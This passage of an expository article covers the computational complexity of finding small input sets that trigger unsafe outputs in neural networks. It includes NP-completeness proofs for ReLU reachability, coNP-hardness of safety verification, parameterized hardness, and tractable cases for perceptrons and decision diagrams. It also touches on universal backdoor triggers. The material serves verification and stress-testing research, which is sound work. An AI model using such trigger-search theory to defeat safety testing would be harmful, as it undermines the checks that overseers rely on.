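# Computational limits on finding small input sets that trigger unsafe behaviour in AI models

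## The search problem and the complexity terms it needs

A machine-learning model can behave safely on almost every input and still fail when a few particular things occur together. Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It can give some indication of how hard it is to find such a combination or to prove that none exists. The subject has no settled name, and its results are spread across research on neural network verification, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model err), backdoors (hidden behaviour planted in a model), and explanations of model decisions.

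Suppose a model screens payment requests, and each request has 1,000 yes/no features. The model reliably blocks fraudulent requests except when three particular features are on together, such as a first-time recipient, an invoice in a foreign currency and a due date on a public holiday. A tester who switches on one feature at a time runs 1,000 tests and finds nothing wrong. Testing every pair takes another 499,500 tests and also finds nothing. There are 166,167,000 triples, and only one of them triggers the failure. Random testing does not help much either, because if each feature is independently on in one request out of a hundred, all three are on together in one request out of a million.

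The tester can use a shortcut if the failure persists no matter which other features are on. The tester switches on all 1,000 features, then switches them off one at a time, restoring any feature whose removal stops the failure. After about 1,000 runs, only the three features that trigger it are left on. But this condition isn't guaranteed to hold in an ordinary model. A fourth feature, such as a flag for manual review, may suppress the failure, so that the run with everything on looks safe.

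### The general problem

In general there is a model M, a list of n optional elements (features, words, documents) and a size bound k. There is also an unsafe predicate U, a quick test that returns "yes" when an output counts as unsafe, for instance when an agent's command would delete files outside its working folder. A trigger is a choice of elements that makes the output unsafe. Writing M(S) for the output when exactly the elements in S are present, the question is:

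*Is there a set S of at most k of the n elements such that U(M(S)) = yes?*

U must be a quick test. No such test exists for harm that shows up only months later or that experts cannot agree on, so those cases are difficult even before the search begins.

A problem that takes a lot of computation to solve is different from one that no algorithm can solve. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs programs for which no algorithm can decide, input by input, whether the program behaves unsafely. Each of them first runs some other program and turns unsafe only if that other program finishes, so a correct safety checker would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can. The paper adds that the unsafe inputs below any one fixed length form a decidable set, because a finite table can list them, although no single procedure gives the right answers for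 every length. This obstacle does not apply to a neural network of fixed size, because it finishes after a known number of steps on each input. Trying every set of at most k elements therefore always settles the question above, and the remaining issue is how much computation that takes.

### Three meanings of "small"

A "small input set" can be any of three things, and the corresponding problems differ in difficulty.

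1. *A few changed features of one input.* The starting input x is safe, and the elements are changes to it. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define this for yes/no features under the name Minimum Change Required: given a model, an input x and a number k, is there an input y that differs from x in at most k features and gets a different output? They had explanations in mind (what would a rejected applicant have to change?), but if the second output is the unsafe one, this is the trigger problem.

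2. *A small universal trigger.* This is a fixed piece of input, such as a patch of pixels or a phrase, that causes the unsafe output whatever the rest of the input is. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a version for backdoors: given a patch of input positions, a finite list of permitted values and a target output, can someone fill the patch so that every input carrying it gets the target output?

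3. *A set of k whole inputs.* Here the elements are complete documents or records that do harm only in combination, as when an assistant reads k retrieved documents in one session. Some violations need two inputs by their very definition. Regulation in credit scoring, as Wurm notes, can require that a risk score never fall when a risk factor rises. No single application can break that rule. A pair can.

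The explanation literature has its own terms for the first two. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) defines a local contrastive explanation as a set of features of one input such that changing only those features can change the model's answer. It defines a global abductive explanation as a partial input that fixes the answer for every complete input containing it. Like most work on exact hardness, the paper assumes full access to the model's internal structure. This assumption makes the negative results stronger, because anyone with full access can run any test that an outsider can, so a problem that is hard with full access is at least as hard without it.

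### Deciding, finding, minimising, proving absence

Searching for a trigger may mean deciding whether one of size at most k exists, finding one, finding the smallest, or proving that none exists. Complexity theory mostly works with decision problems like the first, which have a yes or no answer for each instance. Barceló and colleagues point out that if the decision problem is hard, finding the smallest trigger is hard too, because comparing its size with k answers the decision problem.

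Conversely, a fast procedure for the yes/no question would also give a fast way to find a smallest trigger in the general problem, so little is lost by studying the yes/no form. With n = 1,000, the searcher first finds the smallest k with a yes answer in about ten questions, by repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes. The searcher then removes one element from the list and asks again with the same k, putting the element back only if the answer changes to no. After one such question for each of the 1,000 elements, those left on the list are exactly a smallest trigger.

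Ordyniak and colleagues treat a weaker version of "smallest" as a separate problem. A trigger is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it is also a trigger. When the switch-off procedure in the payment example works, it gives a subset-minimal trigger, but not necessarily the smallest one. If the same model also had a separate two-feature trigger, the procedure could end on the three-feature trigger and never find the smaller one.

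One run of the model is enough to confirm a trigger, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every permitted set. Verification means proving this kind of claim about all permitted sets.

### NP, coNP and the second level

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance size n, such as n² or n³. In complexity theory, "efficient" means running in polynomial time. P is the class of decision problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve.

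NP contains the problems whose yes answers have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Can changing at most k features make this input unsafe?" is in NP because the trigger itself proves a yes answer, and running the model once checks it. coNP contains the problems whose no answers have such a proof. "Is the model safe on every input in this set?" is in coNP because a single unsafe input proves that the answer is no. Nobody knows a general way to give short, checkable proofs of yes answers to such questions, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

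A universal trigger goes beyond both. It must make the model unsafe in every context, so a single run confirms very little about a proposed phrase. The question has the form "there is a choice such that for every input a condition holds", and problems of that form make up Sigma-2, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* (2009) defines the hierarchy by such alternations of "there is" and "for all", with NP and coNP at the first level. The conjecture that all the levels are distinct is stronger than P ≠ NP.

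Wurm shows that, for a broad family of networks, the quantifiers in a problem's statement give an upper bound on its complexity. The family includes ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. One "there is" over inputs puts the problem in NP, one "for all" puts it in coNP, and "there is" followed by "for all" puts it in Sigma-2. A problem with a complicated statement may still be easy, and proving that it is as hard as the bound allows requires a reduction.

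A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another, which shows that the second is at least as hard as the first. Barceló and colleagues reduce Vertex Cover to Minimum Change Required. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that touches every edge, and the Vertex Cover problem is to decide whether a graph has one with at most k vertices. The translation builds a model with one yes/no feature per vertex that outputs 1 exactly when every edge has at least one endpoint switched on. ReLU units can compute this because, for inputs that are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − a) is NOT a, and max(0, a + b − 1) is a AND b. The starting input has every feature off, which gives an output of 0, and an output of 1 counts as unsafe. Changing at most k features can then produce an unsafe output if and only if the graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. In a triangle, one vertex is not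 enough because the opposite edge stays uncovered, but two vertices are.

A hardness proof reduces a known hard problem to the new one, so a fast algorithm for finding triggers would also give a fast algorithm for Vertex Cover. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Hardness and completeness are defined the same way for other classes. Minimum Change Required for ReLU networks is NP-complete because it is in NP and Vertex Cover, which is NP-complete, reduces to it. This is a worst-case result about networks that encode difficult graphs, and networks produced by ordinary training may or may not resemble them.

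Because switching on more features never undoes the unsafe output in this example, the switch-off procedure works and finds a subset-minimal trigger quickly. The problem is hard only when the trigger must also be small.

One response is to accept a trigger that is somewhat larger than the smallest possible one. The approximation ratio is the maximum factor by which the solution's size may exceed the smallest possible size. If the smallest trigger has five elements, an algorithm with a ratio of 2 returns one with at most ten. Vertex Cover has a simple algorithm with that ratio. It picks any uncovered edge, adds both endpoints to the cover, and repeats until every edge is covered. The picked edges share no vertices, and every cover must contain at least one endpoint of each, so the result is at most twice the minimum size.

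### What a small k buys

In a search for small triggers, n may be in the thousands and k may be five. NP-completeness treats n and k alike, but parameterized complexity treats them separately. In this theory, a parameter is a measured size of the instance other than its total length, such as k. Machine-learning writers, including Wurm, use the same word for the numbers that a network learns in training. Here those numbers are always called weights, and "parameter" means a measured size.

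For n = 1,000, the table compares the number of sets that an exhaustive search must try with the running time of an algorithm that takes 2^k times n steps.

| k | Sets of exactly k elements | 2^k × n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | about 8.25 trillion | 32,000 |
| 10 | about 2.63 × 10^23 | 1,024,000 |

At a thousand model runs per second, testing the 8.25 trillion sets for k = 5 would take about 260 years. The 32,000 steps would take 32 seconds if each step took as long as a model run. Doubling n to 2,000 multiplies the first running time by about 32 and the second by 2.

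Vertex Cover does have an algorithm of nearly this kind. *Parameterized Algorithms* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a doorman who must prevent every fight among n guests by turning away at most k of them. If two guests would fight, one of them has to go. The algorithm turns away the first and continues with k − 1 refusals left; if that fails, it tries the second. The choices double at most k times, so there are at most 2^k branches and about 2^k · k · n steps in total. For 1,000 guests and k = 10, this is about ten million steps. The algorithm saves time because each unresolved fight narrows the next choice to two people. A run in which an arbitrary model behaves safely does not narrow the tester's next choice in this way, and much of what follows depends on whether such runs do so for particular kinds of model.

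A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · n^c, where c is a constant and f depends only on k. Trying all sets takes roughly n^k steps, which is also polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent rises with k. The definition places no limit on how fast f grows, so a fixed-parameter algorithm can still be too slow to use. For example, if f(k) = 2^(2^k) and c = 1, then n = 1,000 and k = 5 would take about 4.3 trillion steps, while there are only about 8.3 trillion sets of five to try.

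For other problems, nobody has found an algorithm with a running time of the form f(k) · n^c. The standard example is Clique, which asks whether a group of n people contains k who all know one another. *Parameterized Algorithms*, a chapter by Fomin, Lokshtanov and colleagues, explains that NP-hardness cannot rule out a fixed-parameter algorithm for Clique, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time for each fixed k. The chapter contrasts this with colouring a graph so that neighbours differ, which is NP-complete with just three colours, so keeping the number of colours small does not help.

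The classes of the W-hierarchy, W[1], W[2] and so on up to W[P], are defined by asking whether switching on exactly k inputs of a circuit of logic gates can make it output 1, which is very close to the trigger problem. For W[t], the circuit has bounded depth, and a path through it may pass through at most t gates with an unlimited number of incoming wires. For W[P], any circuit is allowed. Clique is complete for W[1], and Dominating Set, which asks for k people who between them know everyone else, is complete for W[2]. Theorists believe that problems hard for any of these classes are not fixed-parameter tractable, though this is unproven, as is P ≠ NP.

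Whether a problem is fixed-parameter tractable depends on which quantity is the parameter. Clique is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is Δ, the largest number of acquaintances anyone has, because after guessing one member, the search only has to consider that person's acquaintances. Fomin and colleagues give the running time as about 2^Δ · Δ² · n, and call it feasible for Δ = 20 even when n is quite large. For a neural network, the possible parameters include the number of layers and the number of input features, and a search that is intractable with k alone as the parameter could in principle be tractable with one of those.

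The Exponential Time Hypothesis turns such negative results into specific lower bounds on running time. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or not b or c", each joining three variables or their negations. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. This would rule out a running time of 2^√n but not 1.3^n. The hypothesis is unproven, and stronger than P ≠ NP. If it holds, Clique has no algorithm with running time f(k) · n^o(k), so trying all sets is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. The same lower bound then applies to any trigger problem into which Clique can be translated with k growing by at most a constant factor, which rules out even a running time like n^√k.

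## Finding a single unsafe input

Without the size bound k, the question is whether any permitted input makes the model's output unsafe. For ReLU networks, researchers call this problem reachability. An instance consists of a network with known weights, a region of permitted inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. Linear inequalities describe both the region and the unsafe set. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. In one example, the region contains the sensor readings for another aircraft that is close and on a collision course, and the unsafe output is the advice that the present course is clear.

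Sensor readings are real numbers, so a region usually contains infinitely many inputs and nobody can test them all. A finite method still exists because a ReLU network computes a function with finitely many linear pieces.

### Trying every activation pattern

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. It is active and outputs this sum if the sum is positive, and inactive and outputs zero if the sum is negative. If the sum is exactly zero, the unit can be counted as either. An activation pattern assigns one of these two states to every unit in the network. For all inputs that share a pattern, the network's output is a linear function of the input.

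Here is a network with one input x between 0 and 3, two ReLU units and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x − 1.5), y = h₁ − 2h₂.

Suppose that y is unsafe when it is at least 0.4. A tester who tries x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gets the outputs 0, 0, 0 and −1 and sees nothing wrong. Going through the four patterns finds every unsafe input:

| h₁ | h₂ | Condition on x | Output y | Unsafe inputs |
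|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x ≥ 1.5 | 2 − x | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| active | inactive | 1 ≤ x ≤ 1.5 | x − 1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1.5 | impossible | none |
| inactive | inactive | x ≤ 1 | 0 | none |

The same idea proves that reachability is in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, give the argument for a network with r ReLU units:

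1. Guess a pattern, which takes one bit per unit.
2. For each active unit, write down that its sum is at least zero and that its output equals the sum. For each inactive unit, write down that its sum is at most zero and that its output is zero.
3. Add the inequalities that describe the permitted region and the unsafe outputs.
4. Solve the resulting linear program, meaning a system of linear equations and inequalities. Polynomial-time algorithms either find a solution to such a system or establish that it has none.

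If an unsafe input exists, the system built from its pattern has a solution. Conversely, any solution includes values for the inputs, and the equations force every unit to take the value it would have on those inputs, so those values are an unsafe input. The pattern is the short proof that NP requires, and "guessing" it only means that it doesn't matter how it was found.

Katz and colleagues used the unsafe input itself as the proof, which can be checked by running the network on it. This leaves a gap, because a real number can have infinitely many digits, and an input containing such a number can't be written out in full. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) closes the gap using the linear program. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose numbers are fractions of length polynomial in the length of the program. So whenever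 an unsafe input exists, there is one short enough to write down and check.

The proof also gives an exact algorithm, which runs steps 2 to 4 for each of the 2^r patterns. A network with 20 units requires 1,048,576 linear programs, which take about 17 minutes at a thousand per second. The aircraft networks of Katz and colleagues have 300 ReLU units each, so each requires about 2 × 10^90 linear programs. At the same speed, these would take about 2 × 10^87 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10^17 seconds.

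Most of these programs may be unnecessary. In the small example, one of the four patterns contradicts itself, and a single contradiction between two units rules out a quarter of all patterns in a network of any size. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the 300-unit networks with a solver that considers a unit's two states separately only when it has to. Far fewer than 2^r patterns actually occur when a network has few inputs and few layers. However, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number that occur still grows quickly with the number of inputs and the number of layers.

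Sälzer and Lange point out that reachability takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU units. The running time is at most 2^r times a polynomial in the instance size, where r is the number of ReLU units, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in r. This bound doesn't help much with a network of thousands of units, but it does show that the difficulty comes from the ReLU units. A network with a million inputs and no ReLU units needs one linear program, and each additional ReLU unit can double the number of programs.

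A solver can also choose which units are active within a single system of constraints. Sälzer and Lange describe the standard translation for a unit with sum s. It sets s = y − t, where y and t are both at least zero, and adds a 0/1 variable. If this variable is 0, t must be 0, so the unit is active and outputs y = s. If it is 1, y must be 0 and the unit is inactive. The translation needs finite bounds on each sum, which exist whenever the region bounds every input. It doesn't remove the exponential worst case, since solving systems with 0/1 variables is NP-complete.

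### Encoding a formula as a network

A reduction from 3-SAT shows that no algorithm, even one that avoids trying patterns, solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The reduction from Vertex Cover does not show that finding a single unsafe input is hard, because without a size bound, switching on every feature of that network always produces the unsafe output. A 3-SAT formula allows conditions like "not a", so switching a feature on can help satisfy one condition but violate another.

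Each condition in a 3-SAT formula is called a clause, and the three variables or negated variables in it are its literals. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true. Wurm translates a formula with n variables and m clauses into a ReLU network in three steps.

**Literals.** Each variable a has one real-valued input z, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Two ReLU units compute a value for the literal a, and two more compute a value for "not a":

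value of a = 2·max(0, z − ½) − 2·max(0, z − 1)

value of not a = 2·max(0, ½ − z) − 2·max(0, −z)

The value of a is 0 for z up to ½, rises linearly to 1 at z = 1, and stays at 1 for larger z. The value of "not a" is 1 for z up to 0, falls linearly to 0 at z = ½, and stays at 0 for larger z. The two values are never both positive, and at z = ½ both are 0.

Let s be the sum of the three literal values in a clause. Two ReLU units compute max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), which equals s when s is at most 1 and equals 1 when s is larger. A clause therefore counts once whether one, two or three of its literals are true.

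**Output.** A final unit adds up the clause values.

The network has 4n + 2m + 1 units, and a program can write it down in time proportional to the length of the formula. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. If an output of m counts as unsafe, the 0/1 inputs that trigger it are exactly the satisfying assignments.

Take the formula with these three clauses:

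- C₁: a or b or c
- C₂: not a or b or not c
- C₃: not a or not b or c

Its network has 3 inputs and 4·3 + 2·3 + 1 = 19 units. An output of 3 is unsafe. The table gives the clause values for several inputs.

| Inputs for a, b, c | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
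| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, a is 0.4, "not b" is 0.6 and c is 0.8, while the three opposite literals are 0. C₁ adds up to 1.2 and C₃ to 1.4, so both count as 1. The literals in C₂ are all 0.

Wurm shows that an in-between input can reach an output of m only if some true/false assignment does. The proof rounds each input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise, which never lowers the output. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its literals are false. For a false literal a, the original input was at most ½, so the value of a was exactly 0. For a false literal "not a", the original input was above ½, so the value of "not a" was also exactly 0. The clause therefore contributed nothing before rounding either. Every other clause contributes 1 after rounding and contributed at most 1 before. In the table, (0.7, 0.2, 0.9) rounds to (1, 0, 1), and both give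 2, while (0.7, 0.2, 0.5) gives 1 and rounds to (1, 0, 0), which gives 3.

The largest output over all real inputs is therefore m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it isn't. So a fast algorithm for reachability would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Since reachability is also in NP, it is NP-complete. The threshold for "unsafe" can be m − ½, so the hardness does not depend on output differences small enough for rounding errors to hide.

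The same network also works for models with yes/no features, because 0/1 inputs are enough to encode the formula. The general question from the payment example is therefore NP-complete for ReLU networks even when k equals n, meaning that a trigger may contain any number of features.

Random testing does badly on these networks. With the threshold at m − ½, every unsafe input rounds to a satisfying assignment. If a formula with 50 variables has only one satisfying assignment, an input whose 50 values are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has less than a one in 10^15 chance of being unsafe.

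The small size of the network also limits how much any algorithm can improve on trying all patterns. The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the sparsification lemma together imply that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^o(n + m). The number of units r grows only in proportion to n + m, so under the same hypothesis no algorithm solves reachability in time 2^o(r) times a polynomial in the instance size. Better algorithms might reduce 2^r to, say, 1.1^r, a big gain in practice, but the worst-case running time would still be exponential in the number of units.

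### An error in the first proof, and simpler networks

Katz and colleagues were the first to claim that the problem is NP-complete, in an appendix to *Reluplex*. Their reduction also starts from 3-SAT but has simpler units. It gives "not a" the value 1 − a, and gives a clause the value 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of the values of the clause's three terms. These formulas work for inputs of 0 and 1 but not for those in between. For example, no truth value of a satisfies both "a or a or a" and "not a or not a or not a", but at a = ½ each clause has a sum of 1.5 and counts as true.

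The authors knew that they had to exclude such inputs, and added units to each input x that compute

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, and claimed that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = ½ both terms are zero, so the input passes. Sälzer and Lange found the mistake and noted that every x between 0 and 1 passes. In their corrected version, the extra units compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, and the unsafe set requires it to be zero. According to Sälzer and Lange, Katz and colleagues also repaired this part in a longer version of their paper, but left the gap about the length of the unsafe input. Neither mistake affected the truth of the claim.

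Sälzer and Lange then asked how simple a network can be before the problem becomes easy. Their 2022 paper proves NP-hardness for networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of ReLU units between input and output, and a single output number. Each input lies between 0 and 1, and the network computes

the sum of |x − ½| over all n inputs, minus the sum of max(0, 1 − s) over all m clauses.

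In this formula, s is again the sum of the literal values, with 1 − x as the value of a negated variable. The |x − ½| terms add up to at most n/2, and they reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. At such an input, each unsatisfied clause subtracts 1, so the output reaches n/2 only at a satisfying assignment. For the three-clause formula above, this construction takes 9 ReLU units instead of 19. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 1.5, which is n/2, and (1, 0, 1) gives 0.5 because it makes C₂ false.

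Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard even when all weights and constants come from a set of three numbers, one negative, one positive and zero. This includes networks that use only −1, 0 and 1, if some units may pass their sums on unchanged. Storing a network's weights at very low precision therefore doesn't make the worst case easy.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that the problem is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their result holds for every threshold on the output and every input region that contains a ball, however small. They say that hardness for this kind of network had been an open question, although Sälzer and Lange had already proved it for inputs between 0 and 1.

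Their reduction starts from a problem about cuts. A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two groups, and its weight is the sum of the weights on the edges between the groups. Edge weights may be negative, and deciding whether any cut has positive weight is NP-complete. The network has one input per vertex and two ReLU units per edge, and computes the sum of w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges, where w is the weight of the edge between vertices i and j. Suppose a triangle has weight 3 between vertices 1 and 2, −1 between 1 and 3, and −4 between 2 and 3. Separating vertex 1 from the others gives a cut of weight 3 − 1 = 2, and the corresponding input (1, 0, 0) gives an output of 2.

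Other inputs produce a positive output only if some cut has positive weight. As a threshold rises from the smallest input value to the largest, it divides the vertices into those with values above it and those with values below it. Each division is a cut, and the output is the sum of the cuts' weights, each multiplied by the distance the threshold moves while that division stays the same. If no cut has positive weight, this sum cannot be positive.

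Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. In the triangle, (0.001, 0, 0) gives an output of 0.002. So if any input gives a positive output, there are inputs arbitrarily close to the all-zero input that do too. Froese and colleagues add constants to the units to move this point to the middle of any chosen region and raise the output to any threshold.

Testers often check whether small changes to one input can make a model err. Allowing only smaller changes does not make this check easier in the worst case. The worst-case networks are unusual, however, because all their units switch between active and inactive exactly at the tested input. If no unit's sum is exactly zero at that input, a small enough region around it has only one activation pattern, and a single linear program can determine whether any input there makes the model err. That region may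 be much smaller than the one the tester cares about.

Like the Vertex Cover result, these proofs concern worst cases and do not show that trained networks are hard to search. But according to a result that Wurm cites, exact verification remains hard when random noise perturbs all the weights, so small accidental irregularities in the weights don't make it easy.

### Why safety is harder to prove than danger

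The answer to the verification problem is yes exactly when the answer to the reachability problem is no. Reachability is NP-complete, so verification is coNP-complete. Some papers, including *Reluplex*, call verification NP-complete, but there the term refers to the question of whether a violation exists.

Deciding whether a network has an unsafe input takes as much computation as deciding whether it has none, since an algorithm only has to reverse its answer. But while anyone can confirm an unsafe input with a single run of the network, a developer who searches for a year and finds none may have nothing from the search that an outside auditor could check quickly.

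Trying all patterns does produce a proof of safety, but the proof can be extremely long. In the two-unit network, suppose that only outputs of at least 0.6 are unsafe. The network is then safe, and four contradictions prove it:

- With both units active, x is at least 1.5, but an unsafe output requires x to be at most 1.4.
- With only h₁ active, x is at most 1.5, but an unsafe output requires x to be at least 1.6.
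- With only h₂ active, x would have to be both at most 1 and at least 1.5.
- With neither active, the output is 0.

Each line is easy to check. Whenever a linear program has no solution, there is a short proof, found by multiplying some of the inequalities by suitable numbers and adding them up to get an impossible statement such as 0 ≥ 1. But a network of 300 units may need a line for each of its 2 × 10^90 patterns.

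Many safe networks have a much shorter proof of safety. In this example, h₂ is never negative, so y is at most h₁, and x is at most 3, so h₁ is at most 2. This proves that y never reaches 2.1, without checking any patterns. Practical verifiers rely heavily on bounds of this kind.

If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists expect, then under any fixed system of proofs that a computer can check quickly, some safe networks have no short proof of safety, however much computation the developer uses to look for one. This follows from Wurm's networks, which are safe exactly when the corresponding formula has no satisfying assignment. If every safe network had a short proof of safety, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short, checkable proof that it is unsatisfiable, and NP and coNP would be equal.

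## Triggers that change at most k features of an input

A tester often starts from an input x that the model handles safely and wants to know how few changes would make the output unsafe. This is the problem Minimum Change Required, in which at most k of the n yes/no features of x may flip, in either direction. Reachability, by contrast, puts no limit on how much an unsafe input may differ from a safe one.

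Although the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks with hidden layers, Barceló and colleagues prove that it can be solved in polynomial time for two simpler kinds of model, perceptrons and free binary decision diagrams. They use this comparison to measure interpretability, on the view that a model is easier to interpret if a computer can answer such questions about it quickly.

### Two kinds of model that are easy to search

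A perceptron is a network without hidden layers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero. Suppose that a perceptron blocks a payment request when

4a − 5b + 3c − 2d + 1 ≥ 0,

and that a fraudulent request has a, c and d on and b off. The total is 6, so the model blocks the request. Turning a off would lower the total by 4, turning b on would lower it by 5, and turning c off would lower it by 3. Turning d off would raise it by 2.

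Each flip changes the total by the same amount regardless of the other features, so the best k flips are the k that lower the total most. For k = 1, turning b on leaves a total of 1, and the model still blocks the request. For k = 2, turning a off as well lowers the total to −3, and the model allows the request. The smallest trigger therefore changes two features. With 1,000 features, the search mostly consists of sorting 1,000 numbers.

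A tester may be able to find a perceptron's smallest trigger quickly but have no fast way to calculate exactly what share of all inputs is unsafe. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the inputs to which a perceptron gives a particular answer is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. A fast algorithm can still estimate the count for a perceptron to within any chosen percentage, but under standard assumptions not even a randomised algorithm can do this quickly for ReLU networks.

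A binary decision diagram is a flowchart of yes/no tests. Each inner node tests one feature and has a "no" exit and a "yes" exit, and every path ends at a node that gives the model's answer. The diagram is free if no path tests the same feature twice. A decision tree is a free diagram whose paths never merge after they split. Ordered diagrams, in which all paths test the features in the same order, are also free. Ordyniak and colleagues note in the 2024 version of their paper that ordered diagrams can represent the decisions of naive Bayes classifiers.

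Barceló and colleagues find the smallest change by working backwards through the diagram, a method they extend from earlier work on ordered diagrams:

1. Give each end node a cost of 0 if its answer differs from the model's present answer, and an infinite cost if it is the same.
2. Move up to any node whose two exits both lead to nodes with known costs. Following the exit that matches the feature's value in x adds nothing to the cost, and following the other exit adds 1, because that feature must flip. The node's cost is the smaller of the two results.
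3. Repeat until the starting node has a cost. This is the smallest number of flips that changes the answer.

Here is a diagram with five inner nodes. A fraudulent request with every feature off goes from node 1 through node 2 to "blocked". The unsafe answer is "let through".

| Node | Feature tested | If no | If yes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | public holiday | blocked | let through | 1 + 0 = 1 |
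| 4 | round amount | blocked | node 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 3 | manual review | node 5 | blocked | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 2 | foreign currency | blocked | node 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 1 | first-time recipient | node 2 | node 3 | smaller of 0 + 3 and 1 + 1 = 2 |

The smallest trigger has two features, the first-time recipient and the public holiday. They can be found by starting at node 1 and taking the exit that requires fewer changes at each node. The method looks at each node once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the diagram. If the minimum number of changes at node 1 is greater than k, the calculation also proves that no trigger of k or fewer features exists.

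The method requires a free diagram, in which no path tests the same feature twice. Otherwise, the path with the fewest changes might need a feature to be off at one node and on at another, and no input could follow it. Without this restriction the problem is NP-hard, because a diagram can check the clauses of a 3-SAT formula one after another, using three nodes per clause. An input then reaches the unsafe answer if it satisfies every clause and a safe answer otherwise.

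Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can convert every ReLU network into a free diagram. If one existed, a tester could convert any network and then run the backwards method, which would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

### What changes when k is small

Ordyniak and colleagues show that exhaustive search, which takes roughly n^k model runs, places the problem in the class XP for any model that runs in polynomial time. XP contains the problems solvable in time n^f(k). The practical question is whether networks allow a fixed-parameter algorithm.

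The proof that the problem is NP-complete does not show that small triggers are hard to find. The networks in that proof encode Vertex Cover, which a known algorithm solves quickly when k is small, so anyone who can read the graph off the weights can quickly find a small trigger in one of these networks. A proof that small triggers are hard to find has to start from a problem that is hard even when k is small.

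Suppose first that the model is an arbitrary circuit of logic gates that outputs 0 when every input is off. Minimum Change Required is then the problem of deciding whether switching on at most k inputs can make the output 1. This is nearly the same as weighted circuit satisfiability, which requires exactly k inputs to be on and defines the class W[P].

It does not matter whether a trigger may change at most k features or must change exactly k, because each version of the question can be translated into the other. To translate "at most k" into "exactly k", a program adds k extra inputs that have no effect on the output. If a trigger has fewer than k members, some of these inputs can be added to bring the total to k. To translate in the other direction, the program adds gates that count how many inputs are on and keep the output at 0 until the count reaches k. The starting input does not have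 to be all zeros either. If a NOT gate is placed after each feature that starts on, flipping any feature has the same effect as switching an input from 0 to 1.

Finding a small trigger in an arbitrary circuit is therefore W[P]-complete. The problem is also W[P]-hard for ReLU networks with any number of layers, because Barceló and colleagues show that any circuit can be translated into a ReLU network in polynomial time. The translation uses the NOT and AND units from the Vertex Cover reduction and combines them to make OR gates, since "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)". The trigger stays the same size.

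W[P] is the top of the W-hierarchy, so the search in an arbitrary deep network is among the hardest cases in this theory. The difficulty may come from depth, and shallow networks may still allow a fast algorithm for small k.

### A hard network with one hidden layer

A small k does not make these triggers easy to find, at least in the worst case. The proof uses Hitting Set, the problem of deciding whether at most k elements can be chosen so that every set in a given list contains at least one of them. Dominating Set is the special case in which each person's set consists of that person and everyone they know. A group of k people then hits every set exactly when everyone outside the group knows someone in it. Since Dominating Set is W[2]-complete, Hitting Set is W[2]-hard.

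The network has one feature for each element and one ReLU unit for each set. Let s be the number of members of a set that are on. The unit computes max(0, 1 − s), which is 1 if no member is on and 0 otherwise. Subtracting this from 1 gives

value of the set = 1 − max(0, 1 − s).

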